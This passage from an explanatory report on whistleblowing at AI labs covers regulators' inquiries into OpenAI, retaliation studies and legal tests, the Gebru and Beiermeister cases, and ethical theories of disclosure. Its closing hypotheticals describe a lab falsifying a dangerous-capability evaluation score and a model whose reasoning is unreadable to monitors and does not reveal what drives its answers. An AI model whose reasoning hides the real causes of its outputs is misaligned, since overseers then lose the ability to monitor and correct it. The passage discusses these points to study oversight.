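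Florida's own case about ChatGPT's effects on users makes more direct use of insiders. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

California could strengthen its case with the emails that two employees sent to OpenAI executives before the breach. Bonta says the company knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring, and the emails might show that its leaders had heard that complaint. A court can usually admit a warning to show that someone received it, even if nobody has proved that the warning was correct. The state can demand the emails from OpenAI without finding out who gave them to the newspaper.

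Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. An OpenAI employee who responded would be doing so voluntarily, but section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would protect a reasonable report of a violation. She would be wise to describe any relevant documents to her own lawyer before copying them, because a right to report doesn't necessarily include a right to take files.

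### Inquiries by other states, the FTC and Congress

Anonymous insiders influenced one official demand within weeks of the breach. In early August 2026, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quoted press reports in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices said that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its tests. The attorneys general were repeating a leak and had no evidence in the letter directly from those four people, but they could use the leak to decide which records to ask for.

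Once a company knows that an investigation or lawsuit is likely, for example because it has received a demand to preserve evidence, employees who discuss the matter in disappearing messages may be destroying records the company has to keep. An employee who only wanted privacy could get into trouble this way, so she should check whether the company has told staff to keep such messages.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential and has not said whether any insider is helping.

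The House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October couldn't make him answer, but that could change when their party takes control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that the party plans to oversee AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee with subpoena power could demand the message that Balesni says authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and could question Balesni and OpenAI's executives under oath. Committees also claim the right to decide whether to respect attorney-client privilege, so OpenAI might find it harder to withhold its lawyers' interviews from Congress than from a court.

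## Retaliation, how often it happens and how it is proved

A committee that makes an employee testify can't guarantee that she will keep her job afterwards. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or other harm that an employer imposes because of a disclosure or objection. Estimates of how often it happens range from about a fifth to about four-fifths of people who report wrongdoing, mainly because researchers have counted very different groups.

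### What happened to people who reported

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (*Journal of Finance*, 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed it. Employees exposed more of the frauds than auditors or the SEC did.

Dyck and colleagues studied 27 cases in which employees spoke up about fraud, and 17 of those employees gave their names. Of the 17, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. That is only 14 people, all from large frauds that became public. In 29% of the named cases there was also a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. The researchers couldn't tell whether those companies had fired people for speaking up or whether the people spoke up because they had lost their jobs.

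*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers a much larger sample, of over 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. According to the employees' court papers, the company fired them in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16% and did not retaliate in 21%. But the Act lets people who sue claim damages for retaliation, which gives them a reason to describe their treatment that way.

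Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same firm. They used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived as a measure of that person's income. By this measure, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower one, five and ten years after they sued, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. This method can miss large losses, because somebody who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would show no loss.

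The figure is also high for famous whistleblowers. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 57% had suffered retaliation, at least 43% had suffered career damage, and four had received death threats. The lowest figure comes from ordinary workplaces. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, as summarised by the CFA Institute, 22% of American workers who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation.

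| Study | Whom it counted | Share reporting retaliation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% | Very few people |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued under the False Claims Act | About 79% | Plaintiffs' own allegations |
| Beri and Baker | 30 notable whistleblowers | 57–67% | Famous, successful cases |
| National Business Ethics Survey | US workers who reported wrongdoing | 22% | Old, and covers every kind of job |

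If our engineer writes to her manager about the empty results folder, the 22% figure is probably the best guide of the four. If newspapers cover her case, the higher figures become more relevant. None of the four is a rate for AI labs, because nobody outside the labs knows how many employees have objected and kept their jobs.

The evidence that money makes people more willing to report is stronger. Rewards under the False Claims Act are especially relevant in American healthcare, because the government pays for much of it. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Dey and colleagues studied the effects of three appeals-court decisions that made rewards more generous in some parts of the country. After the decisions, courts there received 6.9% more lawsuits, the Justice Department investigated them for longer, and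 slightly more of them ended in settlements. Employees were no less likely to complain inside the company first, although critics of rewards had feared they would be. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (*Motivating Whistleblowers*, 2017) also found that rewards increased reporting and did little to crowd out people's other motives.

By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had led more employees to expose fraud. Their data ended in 2004, only two years after Congress passed the act, so the finding isn't strong evidence that job protection doesn't work.

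### Why people's predictions are unreliable

The result of an experiment at VU University in Amsterdam matters for interpreting any survey that asks employees whether they would report a problem. For *To defy or not to defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange recruited 149 students with flyers in a cafeteria and offered them €7 or course credit. A stern experimenter told each student about a sensory deprivation study in which earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, and two had asked to stop but were refused. He asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the dangers, and hinted at paid work later. He then left the student alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a research committee.

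Of the 149, 76.5% wrote the message and did not report him, 14.1% refused to write it, and 9.4% reported him. When 138 other students read a description of the same situation, only 3.6% predicted that they would go along with it, and 64.5% predicted that they would report it. Personality tests did not distinguish the people who reported from the others.

The gap between 64.5% and 9.4% is so large that it would be unwise to trust a lab's assurance that its staff would speak up. The exact percentages don't apply to labs, though, because a researcher there has months to decide and can talk to colleagues but could lose a career, while the students risked almost nothing. The experiment also didn't test retaliation, since nobody punished the 14 students who reported. It does suggest that fear only partly explains silence. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an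 Inflection Point* (2026), a third of more than 1,000 Americans said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. Some of the other two-thirds would probably stay silent too.

### Surveys of AI staff

In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity. The 82% figure is the most striking one about AI staff, but it is also among the weakest. The headline refers to safety, but the question also covered concerns about a system's capability or accuracy, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers. The survey also measured silence and fear, not how often companies punish people.

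AIWI is running an anonymous survey open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops people from speaking and how their companies handle concerns. AIWI says it checks that respondents are genuine by recruiting through known entry points, asking questions that only an insider could answer and removing inconsistent responses. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey.

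AIWI does not appear to have published its survey results. The respondents will be people willing to answer a whistleblowing group's questions, and they may have more complaints than their colleagues. The most frightened employees may also stay away, especially if they notice that AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

Interviews suggest that most insiders may expect retaliation to be subtler than dismissal. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* quotes one who anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A researcher who gets less computing power or stops hearing about meetings may never be able to prove that retaliation was the reason.

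### How a court infers the reason

Employers seldom write down that they are dismissing someone for reporting a danger, so courts usually infer the reason from the circumstances. Suppose our engineer reported that the skipped test broke the lab's published safety framework, and the lab dismissed her three weeks later.

She would have to show that the law protected her report and that somebody involved in the dismissal knew about it. The lab could still be liable if a vice-president who had never heard of the folder dismissed her on the recommendation of the head of safety, who knew about it. The gap of only three weeks would help her, because a court would find it much harder to connect her report to her dismissal after two years. But if the lab had planned to close her team before she complained, the timing would prove little.

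Then she would look at how the lab treated comparable staff. If it says she broke a rule on copying files, she can ask who else broke that rule and whether they kept their jobs. The same question would matter for the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling information. Finally, she would compare the lab's explanations. If the lab cites a reorganisation in the dismissal letter and its lawyers later cite poor performance, a jury may conclude that neither was the real reason.

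How much an employee has to prove depends on which law applies. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, meaning that it helped cause the dismissal, even alongside other reasons. The Supreme Court explained the test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew it. The supervisor, who had given him a strong review a couple of months earlier, recommended removing him. UBS, which said it was in financial difficulty, dismissed him in February 2012.

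A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that he had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer felt any hostility. So if the law protects our engineer's questions, a manager who likes her but moves her off the evaluation team because those questions delay releases could be breaking it.

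Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the decision, the employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a higher standard than "more likely than not". The Court tests it by asking whether the employer would have kept an otherwise identical employee who had not made the report. These cases can take a long time. Murray's was still unresolved in February 2025, when the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision.

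California uses the same two steps for reports under section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, and SB 53 adopts them for safety staff. Since January 2024, the state has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report that section 1102.5 protects. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a legitimate reason. The presumption helps employees most at the start of a case, when they have few of the company's documents. An employer could avoid it by waiting until day 91, and the employee would then have to supply evidence connecting the punishment to the report. SB 53 separately protects warnings about dangers where no law is broken, but the presumption doesn't appear to cover those warnings.

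A generous test helps only people the law covers. The law professor Richard Moberly (2007) studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found that employees won only 3.6% of decisions by Labor Department investigators. Many lost on legal grounds, such as not working for a listed company, before anyone considered the employer's motive.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training data. AIWI notes that her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. The executives asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff.

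Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had objected and why, and agreed on a better process for future papers. Otherwise, she would arrange a last day after her holiday. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's record on diversity and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about it because the documents changed nothing. On 2 December, a vice-president told her that Google was accepting her resignation immediately.

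Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff she had resigned. He said that she had submitted the paper for review only a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased.

A court would first have had to decide whether Google had dismissed Gebru. She had offered to leave on a later date still to be arranged, and Google chose the date for her, so she has a good argument that the company ended her employment. It's less clear that she had made a protected report. The paper described dangers that weren't illegal. A complaint about discrimination can be protected, but section 1102.5 covers reports to people with authority to investigate or correct a violation, and many recipients of her email were ordinary colleagues.

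Knowledge and timing would have been easy to prove. The vice-president's message said parts of the email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager, and gave this as a reason for ending Gebru's employment at once. If the email was protected, Google had come close to admitting that the email contributed to its decision. There was also evidence of how Google treated comparable staff. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of their literature review. Google's best reply would have been that it would have accepted the same ultimatum from anyone. It later changed how it handles some departures, but did not publish the findings of its internal review. Gebru does not appear to have sued, so no court has weighed the two accounts.

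### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that she had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She had told colleagues that she doubted the company could keep such material away from teenagers, and that its safeguards against child-exploitation content were not good enough. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. It says her departure had nothing to do with any issue she raised.

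Opposing a lawful product is not a protected act. Her reported warning about child exploitation is a more promising basis for a claim, because material showing the sexual abuse of children is illegal. If she reasonably believed that OpenAI's product would produce such material, her warning might count as reporting a violation, depending on what she said and to whom. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objection, so the 90-day presumption might also help her.

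OpenAI would then have to produce its evidence. The most important document would probably be the male employee's complaint, especially its date. If he complained before she objected to adult mode, it would be much harder to argue that somebody invented the accusation in response. A court would also want to know whether the investigators knew about her objection, and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of similar conduct. If it had only warned them, it could lose even if the accusation against her were true. OpenAI could still win if her objection had annoyed its leaders, provided it proved that it would have dismissed a supporter of adult mode for the same behaviour. Unlike the lab in the engineer's case, OpenAI has not publicly changed its explanation.

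Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. That is true of outsiders, who have only two incompatible statements and no access to the file, but Beiermeister could demand the file if she sued.

### What speaking could cost

An insider deciding whether to report could estimate the financial cost with a simple formula:

expected cost = p × [L × (1 − q × s) + F] − R

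Here p is the chance that the company dismisses her for the report, and L is the pay and equity she would lose. Her chance of later winning or settling is q, and s is the share of the loss she would then recover. F is her legal fees, and R is the average reward she can expect.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose our engineer has $2 million in unvested equity and would lose $200,000 in salary before finding another job, so L is $2.2 million. She thinks she has a 30% chance of being dismissed and, if she is, a 40% chance of winning or settling, which would recover half of the loss. Her lawyer would cost $100,000, and she expects no reward. Her expected cost is 0.3 × [$2.2 million × 0.8 + $100,000], or $558,000.

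| Remedy | Term it changes | Invented change | New expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous channel that works | p | 30% falls to 10% | $186,000 |
| A court order that restores her job during the case | L | Halves the loss | $294,000 |
| An easier test, such as "contributing factor" | q | 40% rises to 60% | $492,000 |
| A cash reward | R | A 2% chance of $3 million | $498,000 |
| Free legal help | F | $100,000 falls to zero | $528,000 |
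| Double back pay, counting only salary | s | $200,000 more if she wins | $534,000 |

With these numbers, remaining unidentified or keeping her job helps her most, because most of her loss is equity she earns only by staying. Doubling her back pay helps little if a court counts only salary. If her contract also let the lab cancel $3 million of vested shares, the original cost would rise to almost $1.3 million, which is why OpenAI's old exit terms were so effective.

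The result would be quite different for a contractor with no equity who would lose $30,000 in pay and face $30,000 in legal fees. With the same probabilities, the expected cost is $16,200, or $7,200 with free legal help.

Rewards also look less generous for employees of an AI lab than for the whistleblowers in the research. Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower under the False Claims Act can expect about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of the average income loss they measured. The same sum would cover a quarter of the cost to our engineer, and there would be no reward if the danger broke no law. The SEC awarded only $60 million to all its whistleblowers in its 2025 financial year, a steep fall that Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) attributes partly to closer scrutiny of claims.

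The formula leaves out the stress of a lawsuit, the loss of a visa and the value of preventing an accident. It also assumes that p is known, but the available studies aren't enough to estimate it for any lab.

### Where insiders can get help

An employee's own lawyer is the safest person to tell first, because the attorney-client privilege then belongs to the employee. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and works with AIWI, advises insiders to find a lawyer and other support as early as possible, even if they plan to stay anonymous. Some employment lawyers work for a share of what the client wins. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm that represented Frances Haugen, doesn't charge its clients. A lawyer can file a tip with the SEC without naming the client, who remains eligible for a reward.

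A lawyer can help our engineer create the evidence a court would look for later. The engineer could name the broken promise in a dated message to someone with authority to fix it, and keep notes of who replied and when. She should use her own phone and computer to talk to the lawyer.

AIWI connects insiders with independent experts, who can help them judge whether a technical worry is serious, and with organisations that offer legal and other support. The Information reported that when AIWI campaigned for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, one lab sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI also campaigns for new laws. A lawyer has to put the client's interests first, but a campaigning group may benefit from a public story that would hurt the person who tells it.

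Colleagues can help too. Huamani reports that staff at the labs have formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to press for stronger safeguards and help workers act collectively. Psst, another nonprofit, lets insiders store an encrypted account of a concern in a digital safe. Its lawyers look for similar accounts and can put the people who wrote them in touch, so that they don't have to come forward alone.

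## When disclosure is justified

An insider who has found a lawyer and worked out the risks of speaking still has to decide whether it would be right. The law settles only part of this, because a disclosure can be justified even if it is illegal, and the law may allow one that is unfair to the people accused.

Most philosophers who write about whistleblowing assume that it needs a justification. The usual reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, is that employees owe their firm some loyalty, though stronger duties can outweigh it. Ronald Duska replies that employees owe no loyalty because a job is only an exchange of labour for money. Even if he is right, most AI staff have promised to keep their company's secrets, and breaking a promise also needs a justification. But Delmas (2015) points out in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that the moral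 force of a promise depends partly on what was promised. A promise to hide a faked safety test probably isn't binding, even though it is reasonable to promise to protect training code.

### De George's five conditions

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, proposed the best-known test in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. He offered it as a rule of thumb for engineers and other employees of large corporations. In the wording given by Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, an employee may go public about the safety of a product if three conditions hold:

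1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told their superiors about the concern.
3. If the immediate superiors do nothing satisfactory, the employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

An employee must go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong.
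5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

The argument behind the list is that employees owe their employer loyalty but also have a duty to prevent serious harm to other people. If the harm is great enough and gentler methods have failed, the duty to prevent it outweighs loyalty, so they may disclose. But nobody has to make a huge personal sacrifice that will probably achieve nothing, so disclosure becomes a duty only when the evidence is good and speaking out is likely to work.

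De George later relaxed the wording. *The De George Criteria* summarises his 1990 version, in which the first condition is a "substantial threat" of harm and the last is a reasonable chance of success. The change matters for AI because hardly anyone at a lab could show that a model *will* cause a disaster or that a newspaper story *will* prevent one.

### Davis on complicity

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that De George's theory doesn't fit what real whistleblowers do. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists Davis's three objections as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers usually suffer heavily for speaking out, although a duty to help strangers normally doesn't require severe sacrifice. Many expose a wrong that does no harm in the ordinary sense, such as a false record. And they seldom prevent the harm they warn about.

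Davis therefore bases the duty on the employee's own part in the wrong. A person has to reveal what they know, to the public or to someone who can act for it, when all of the following are true:

- They learned it through their work for a legitimate organisation that they joined voluntarily.
- They believe the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
- They believe their own work will contribute to that wrongdoing unless they speak.
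- Both beliefs are justified and true.

The theory's moral premise is that people must not contribute to serious wrongdoing. Disclosure doesn't have to succeed to be justified, because speaking ends the person's complicity even if nobody listens. Davis tested the theory on Roger Boisjoly's testimony about the Challenger disaster. The testimony came too late to save the crew, but it kept Boisjoly from contributing to a false account of their deaths.

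Kline thinks the three paradoxes rest on misreadings of De George and of famous cases. He also objects that complicity can't explain why governments and the public encourage whistleblowing even though it harms companies, their staff and their shareholders. This is a good objection, because the SEC would have little reason to pay for tips if the only purpose were to avoid one's own complicity. But Davis may still be right about what an individual must do, even if the public values disclosure for other reasons.

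His theory also covers only people who still work at the organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would exclude Jeffrey Wigand. It would also exclude most of the named signatories of the Right to Warn letter. The theory could be extended to a former employee whose work the lab still uses, such as an engineer whose test appears in every safety report.

### Bok on dissent, loyalty and accusation

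The moral philosopher Sissela Bok gives potential whistleblowers questions to weigh rather than a checklist. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (Bok, 1980) identifies three elements of whistleblowing, each of which creates its own obligations.

Whistleblowing involves dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. A whistleblower dissents by claiming that people in authority are wrong about something that matters to the public, so she has to check her facts and ask whether the public would benefit from knowing them. She breaches loyalty because colleagues have relied on her, so she should try less damaging routes first and go outside only as a last resort. She also accuses particular people, who may lose their reputations or jobs, so she must be fair to them, leave out private matters unrelated to the danger, and preferably give her name so that they can answer her. The disclosure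 is justified if she has done all this and the benefit to the public outweighs the harm to everybody else.

Bok also thinks that a whistleblower's alarm should concern a present or imminent danger, because a distant risk isn't urgent enough to justify one. Many warnings about AI fail this test. A researcher who fears a model that the lab might build in three years is making a forecast, which usually doesn't require confidential documents. Jacob Coxon, for example, reached a huge audience using almost no confidential documents.

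### When experts disagree about the danger

All three theories require something serious, but informed people at the same lab can differ enormously on how likely an AI disaster is. It helps to compare what a disclosure might prevent with the harm it might do itself. The expected benefit is

p × r × H

where p is the chance of the disaster if nobody speaks, r is the share of that risk the disclosure would remove, and H is the number of people the disaster would kill.

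Suppose that a disaster would kill 10,000 people and that a disclosure would remove a tenth of the risk. The least worried expert puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and the most worried at 1 in 100, so the disclosure would save between 0.1 and 10 lives on average. A confidential report that takes up a few days of a regulator's time seems worthwhile even on the lower estimate. But if publishing a model's design would cause one death on average, by helping other people build something dangerous, publication would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1 in 1,000. That threshold lies between the two estimates, so whether to publish would depend on which expert was right.

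A disclosure that can do little harm needs much less agreement about the danger than one that can do a lot. The formula becomes unreliable when H is the whole human population, because even a tiny probability then seems to justify leaking anything. But if a leak sped up the race between labs, r could be negative, and the same H would count against leaking.

An insider can often avoid the dispute over risk by reporting a fact instead of a forecast. Our engineer only has to show that the lab promised a test and didn't run it, not that the untested model is dangerous. Experts can check whether the lab kept its promise even if their estimates of the risk differ widely.

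### Slow channels and compromised ones

De George's third condition, that an employee first exhaust internal channels, is too strict if read literally. Peter Buxtun worked for the US Public Health Service, which was studying untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. He filed official protests in 1966 and 1968 before giving the story to the press. The *Washington Star* published it in 1972, and the government ended the study that year. The men went without proper treatment while Buxtun went through the internal channels.

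Delmas has a better rule, though she devised it for disclosures of state secrets. She argues that insiders should try lawful routes first unless those routes would be useless. A letter to Thiokol's board on the night before the Challenger launch, for example, would have been useless. The exception needs limits, since a pessimist can call any channel useless. An employee could ask whether anyone inside the lab, other than the subject of the complaint, can stop the conduct before the harm occurs. If so, she should write to that person and set a deadline. She has no good reason to wait if the only available recipient is the head of safety who skipped the test, or if the investigation will take 30 days and the release is in 10.

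A different approach treats disclosure as part of an employee's ordinary job. The philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, as summarised in Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?*, see whistleblowing as the way an organisation corrects itself when a member fails in their role. This describes an evaluation team at a well-run lab very well. But Jing objects that it assumes an organisation that is already open and accountable, and employees of such organisations are the least likely to need outside help.

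Davis does not separately require employees to exhaust internal channels. Those channels matter to him only indirectly, because an employee no longer contributes to a wrong once a manager corrects it.

### Whether the proof has to leave the building

De George's fourth condition requires an employee to have documented evidence, but not to take it out of the lab. How much evidence the employee needs to take depends mainly on who receives the report. An authority that can demand records needs to know that a document exists, who wrote it and where the company keeps it. A reporter can't demand records, so they usually need to see the document itself. Going to the press therefore tends to result in more confidential material leaving the lab.

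Somebody at the lab might delete or alter the file after the employee reports it. She could reduce this risk by recording the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit. She could give the code to her lawyer without revealing what the file contains. If the lab later produced a different version, its code wouldn't match. The mismatch wouldn't prove which version was genuine, so a court would still need her testimony or the lab's backups.

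### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy starts with how easy it is to copy an idea. A lab may run hundreds of expensive experiments to find a design that works, but a competitor who sees the design can skip the failures. So can a hostile state that reads about it in a newspaper. A leak made in good faith can therefore help a foreign government as much as espionage would, and it can't be undone.

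Leaks can speed up competition even when they contain no instructions. If a rival learns that a risky technique works, its managers may decide they have to use it too. Jakub Pachocki raised this worry after the story about Astra. Someone who leaks a hard-to-monitor design as a warning could lead rivals to build more such models.

Partial facts can also mislead. Our engineer found one empty folder, but another team might have run the test and stored the results elsewhere. The lab may be unable to correct a false accusation without revealing more secrets.

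Leaders also respond to leaks by telling staff less, as Facebook did after Frances Haugen's disclosures. At an AI lab, this could deny researchers the information they would need to notice the next danger.

Finally, letting each insider decide alone makes mistaken disclosures more likely. When any member of a group can act for everybody, the decision falls to whoever judges the act most favourably, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing a design would be a mistake, and that each of 100 researchers has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

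Boot's *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* (2018) gives three reasons why publishing state secrets is wrong unless other considerations outweigh them. The leaker breaks a promise, violates the duties of their role and overrides a democratic decision about who controls the information. The first two reasons apply almost unchanged to lab staff. The third is weaker for them because no voter or legislator decided that a particular lab's test results should be secret. But elected legislators did choose to protect trade secrets and to limit which recipients whistleblowers can disclose to with legal protection.

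### What the replies leave standing

Telling an authority in confidence avoids most of these dangers. Rivals don't see the design, and officials can ask the lab for the missing facts before they accuse anyone. The curse is also weaker, since a second person has to agree before anything becomes public. Boot (2022) similarly observes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that public reports raise more ethical questions than reports inside the organisation or to a supervisory authority.

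This reply depends on an authority that can understand the evidence, keep it safe and act on it. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower programme have enough staff and money, accept anonymous reports, and advise people before they decide whether to report. An office without technical staff might not act on a report until after the release, and a careless office could let hackers steal a design.

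The insider can also remove technical detail. Misconduct is usually easy to describe without it. For example, "the lab changed the result" reveals nothing about how the model works. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case suggests that insiders can misjudge what their company considers sensitive, so someone else, preferably a lawyer, should check the edited version.

Independent evaluators can make some leaks unnecessary if they have enough access to find the problem themselves. A lab that worries about leaked fragments misleading the public can supply the rest of the facts, and its complaint is weak if it has refused all outside access. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that trade secrecy and copyright can obstruct disclosure, which is a reason to take whistleblowing seriously in AI.

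The argument that leaks make leaders secretive is harder to answer. In most of the cases AIWI collected, insiders had tried internal channels first, so leaders could probably prevent some leaks by responding to complaints. But when someone does leak, colleagues who never leaked anything lose access too. The case against publishing a working design is very strong, while the case against telling an authority about misconduct is quite weak.

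### A falsified test, reported to a regulator

Suppose a researcher helps test whether a new model gives useful advice on making a dangerous virus. Her lab's policy is not to release a model that gives useful answers to more than 20 of 100 questions. She recorded 31 useful answers. The safety report, which lists her as a contributor, gives the number as 13. Her manager tells her to leave it alone, and the compliance office says it will investigate after the release, which is nine days away. She sends the state attorney general her original score sheet and the safety report, but not the questions or the model's answers.

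De George's first condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the lab itself chose 20 as the limit and she doesn't have to settle how dangerous the model is. The third condition is a problem because she hasn't written to the board, but she could do so the same afternoon and give the directors a few days to reply. One could also argue that a confidential report needs less justification, since De George wrote his conditions for going public. She has good documents, so whether she *must* report depends on whether the attorney general is likely to stop the release or correct the record.

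On Davis's account, she must speak whether or not it helps, because falsifying the result is a serious wrong and her work lends the report credibility. Resigning quietly wouldn't be enough, because her name would still be on the document.

Bok would want her to consider innocent explanations. Perhaps a second reviewer applied a stricter definition of "useful" and rejected 18 of her 31. If she has heard anything like that, fairness requires her to tell the attorney general. She should also say who told her to drop it, and avoid guessing who changed the number.

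All three therefore support the report, with some differences over what she should do first. They disagree much more when the facts change:

| Change to the case | De George | Davis | Bok |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works on advertising and found the score sheet by chance | Same answer | No duty, because her work doesn't support the false report | Same answer, but she has to check more, since she knows less about the test |
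| The attorney general almost certainly won't act | She may report but doesn't have to | She must still report | A weaker case, because the public gains little |
| The lab has already withdrawn the model | No harm left to prevent, unless the lab is still falsifying tests | She must report if her work still supports a false record | A reason for alarm only if the practice continues |

De George's answer is the most convincing in the second row if reporting would end her career and achieve nothing. Davis is more persuasive in the third because other people may still rely on the false result when deciding whether to trust the lab's next model.

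### A model's design, given to a reporter

Suppose a researcher helped to design a model that does most of its reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read. He thinks this makes the model dangerously hard to monitor. No law forbids the design, and nobody has lied about it. He has objected to his manager, the chief scientist and the board, who listened carefully and approved the project. He then sends a reporter the full design document to prove he is right.

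He may satisfy De George's conditions for permission better than the first researcher does. He has told his superiors and exhausted every channel, so only the seriousness of the threat is in dispute. None of the three conditions covers the harm the disclosure itself would do. This is an omission from the list more than from the theory, because De George allows disclosure on the grounds that it prevents harm. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* presents his conditions as a way to minimise harm to everyone affected. On that reading, the researcher shouldn't send the document, since it could help other labs build the same kind of model. Delmas explicitly requires serious precautions against harm from the disclosure.

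The researcher has no duty to publish because the case does not meet De George's last two conditions. The document may prove that the model is hard to read, but an impartial observer could accept that and still think the lab's decision was reasonable. There is also no strong evidence that publication would prevent anything.

Under Davis's theory, the researcher has a duty to speak only if building the model is seriously wrong, because he would then have contributed to the wrong. Even then, publishing the design could make him complicit in a second wrong if a rival used it to build a copy. He would do better to reveal that the model is hard to monitor and withhold the design.

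Bok's theory counts most clearly against him. He seriously disagrees with the leadership and used the internal channels first. But it's hard to say what he is accusing anybody of, since the directors considered the risk and made a decision. He has also broken his promise of secrecy much further than his warning required.

An insider could show the danger through the model's behaviour. He could add a hint to a question, check whether it changed the model's answer, and see whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. If the hint changed the answer in 200 trials and the reasoning mentioned it in only 30, someone reading the reasoning would miss the real cause in 85% of those trials. These figures would still be confidential, but a rival couldn't learn from them how to build the model. He could give the design itself to a regulator or an evaluator with permission to see it. The lab might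 dispute his trials in the press, but an evaluator with access to the model could repeat them.
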